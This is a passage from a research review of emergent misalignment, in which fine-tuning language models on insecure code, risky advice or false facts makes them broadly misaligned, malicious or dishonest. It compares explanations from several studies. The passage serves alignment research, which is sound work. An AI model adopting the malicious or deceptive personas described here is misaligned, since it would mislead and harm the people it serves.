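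After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose one end of the scale 73 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent originally and 48 per cent after training on secure code. Across the four models, the KL divergence between the original distribution of answers and the new one averaged 2.03 bits for insecure code and 0.57 for secure code.

The characters' answers also became less consistent. A measure of how well each character repeated its own answers fell by 75 per cent after training on insecure code and by 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of the drop occurred with either kind of fine-tuning. None of the models showed a clear loss of general knowledge.

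Costa and Vicente then examined the activations of Qwen3-235B as it took on 1,000 characters. At the last layer, the differences between characters spread over about 10 per cent fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code than before. Across all layers, though, the average reduction was only half a percentage point larger with insecure code than with secure code.

These results favour a by-product of training, because evidence that the Assistant is malicious is no reason for a model to answer differently as a tour guide. Ratings of care and fairness also count against a simple switch to a toxic persona. The original models rated both low when they played toxic characters, but most models trained on insecure code rated both highly when they answered as themselves. Still, a model could both infer a malicious author and lose some of its ability to play other characters, and Costa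 and Vicente do not claim that collapse explains all the misalignment.

### Which questions bring out misalignment?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment fades as questions become less like the training data, whereas a new character should show in most conversations. They collected 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how evil its answers were.

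Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, distance and evil had an average rank correlation of −0.73. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which tends to make a correlation stronger than it would be for single prompts. When they simply told a model to be evil, distance made no such difference. Changing only the format of the content, from advice to code or from code to advice, roughly halved misalignment on average.

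One would expect this if changes to the weights mostly affect prompts similar to the training data. It is also consistent with the inference account if a model infers a separate author for each kind of conversation, as in the local personas of Zhao and colleagues. But the account then needs a further rule for how far each inference extends, and similarity to the training data would explain much of the result.

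The study also casts doubt on the idea of one shared persona. In the Olmo model, the direction associated with bad medical advice was similar to the one for bad financial advice (0.77) but almost unrelated to the one for insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Nadaf had found that three misaligned models shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90, but all three had learned from bad advice, so some of that similarity may have come from the format of their training data.

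Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, asked whether a model could learn bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one that had learned the advice better also stayed better aligned. With 320 test questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was 1.5 points out of 100. Misalignment otherwise tended to rise as the model fitted the training data more closely. Both accounts predict this, because a model that learns more from the examples has more chance to infer something about their author or to pick up side effects.

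Misalignment might also come from forgetting, since fine-tuning can overwrite a model's training to be harmless and let behaviour from pretraining return. Zhang and colleagues compared how harmful the fine-tuned and pretrained-only models were on each question. On the two larger sets of questions, the correlation averaged about 0.30, which would account for only about a tenth of the variation.

Activations from before fine-tuning did better, predicting between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in scores. Fine-tuning also changed the activations for training and test prompts in similar ways, especially when the prompts were already alike. This favours accumulation, as do the results on distance, but neither study compared identical responses with different stated reasons.

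A result about chemistry is harder to explain with the inference account. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the most popular answer or the least popular. Both sets caused broad misalignment. The unpopular answers caused more, as one would expect if they suggested a worse author, but it is hard to see why a popular chemistry answer would suggest a bad author at all.

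### Training a model to say what it doesn't believe

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute misalignment to a conflict between what a model says and what it represents as true. The models they trained on wrong answers stated those answers but still gave the correct ones more probability in multiple-choice questions.

A more direct measurement of this conflict used models trained to assert false versions of news facts. A simple classifier used each model's activations to score how strongly the model represented a statement as true. The more strongly a model still represented the original fact as true, the more misaligned it became. The correlation was 0.96, excluding a fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern.

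An observer would reach a similar conclusion, since someone who asserts what they know to be false is lying. The accumulation account can also explain this, because training has to change the model more to produce an answer to which the model assigns a low probability.

The measurements of personas don't settle whether the models infer an author or change as a by-product of training. After training on wrong answers, the models' activations shifted towards dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulation, as the inference account predicts. But the researchers also used these persona directions to compare two sets of training data: instructions to assert a false fact, and descriptions of a world in which it was true. The two sets scored about the same on every trait, although training on the instructions usually caused more misalignment. Filters for harmful content flagged almost none of either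 set. If the models inferred different authors from the two sets, the chosen traits didn't capture the difference.

### What a shared direction can show

A model can have a direction for malicious authors without using Bayes' rule to move along it. Suppose one system uses the rule with the invented probabilities from the insecure-code example. Unexplained insecure code moves it by log(0.98 / 0.02), or 3.9, and insecure code requested for a class moves it by log(0.98 / 0.98), or zero. A second system moves by 1 for any insecure code, whatever the reason. In both systems, removing the direction would prevent misalignment and adding it would cause misalignment.

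The systems differ only in how far each example moves them. Nadaf's first-step test comes closest to measuring this, but it records changes in the probability of particular answers rather than movement along the persona subspace. Harmless chat also changes those probabilities.

Bayes' rule makes a more specific prediction about how prior and evidence combine:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

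If a researcher changes only the prior, the log-odds should shift by the same amount however many examples the model has seen. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tests this for examples in a prompt, where the weights stay fixed. In its account, the examples supply the likelihood, and steering (adding a direction to the activations) changes the prior. In five experiments on personas, the new behaviour followed an S-shaped curve as the number of examples grew. Steering shifted the curve in proportion to its strength, and the two effects were additive, as predicted.

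Fine-tuning would pass a similar test if the same demonstrations changed the log-odds equally from different starting points. In the trading-ship experiment, demonstrations favouring the charter nearly did this, but those favouring profit did not.
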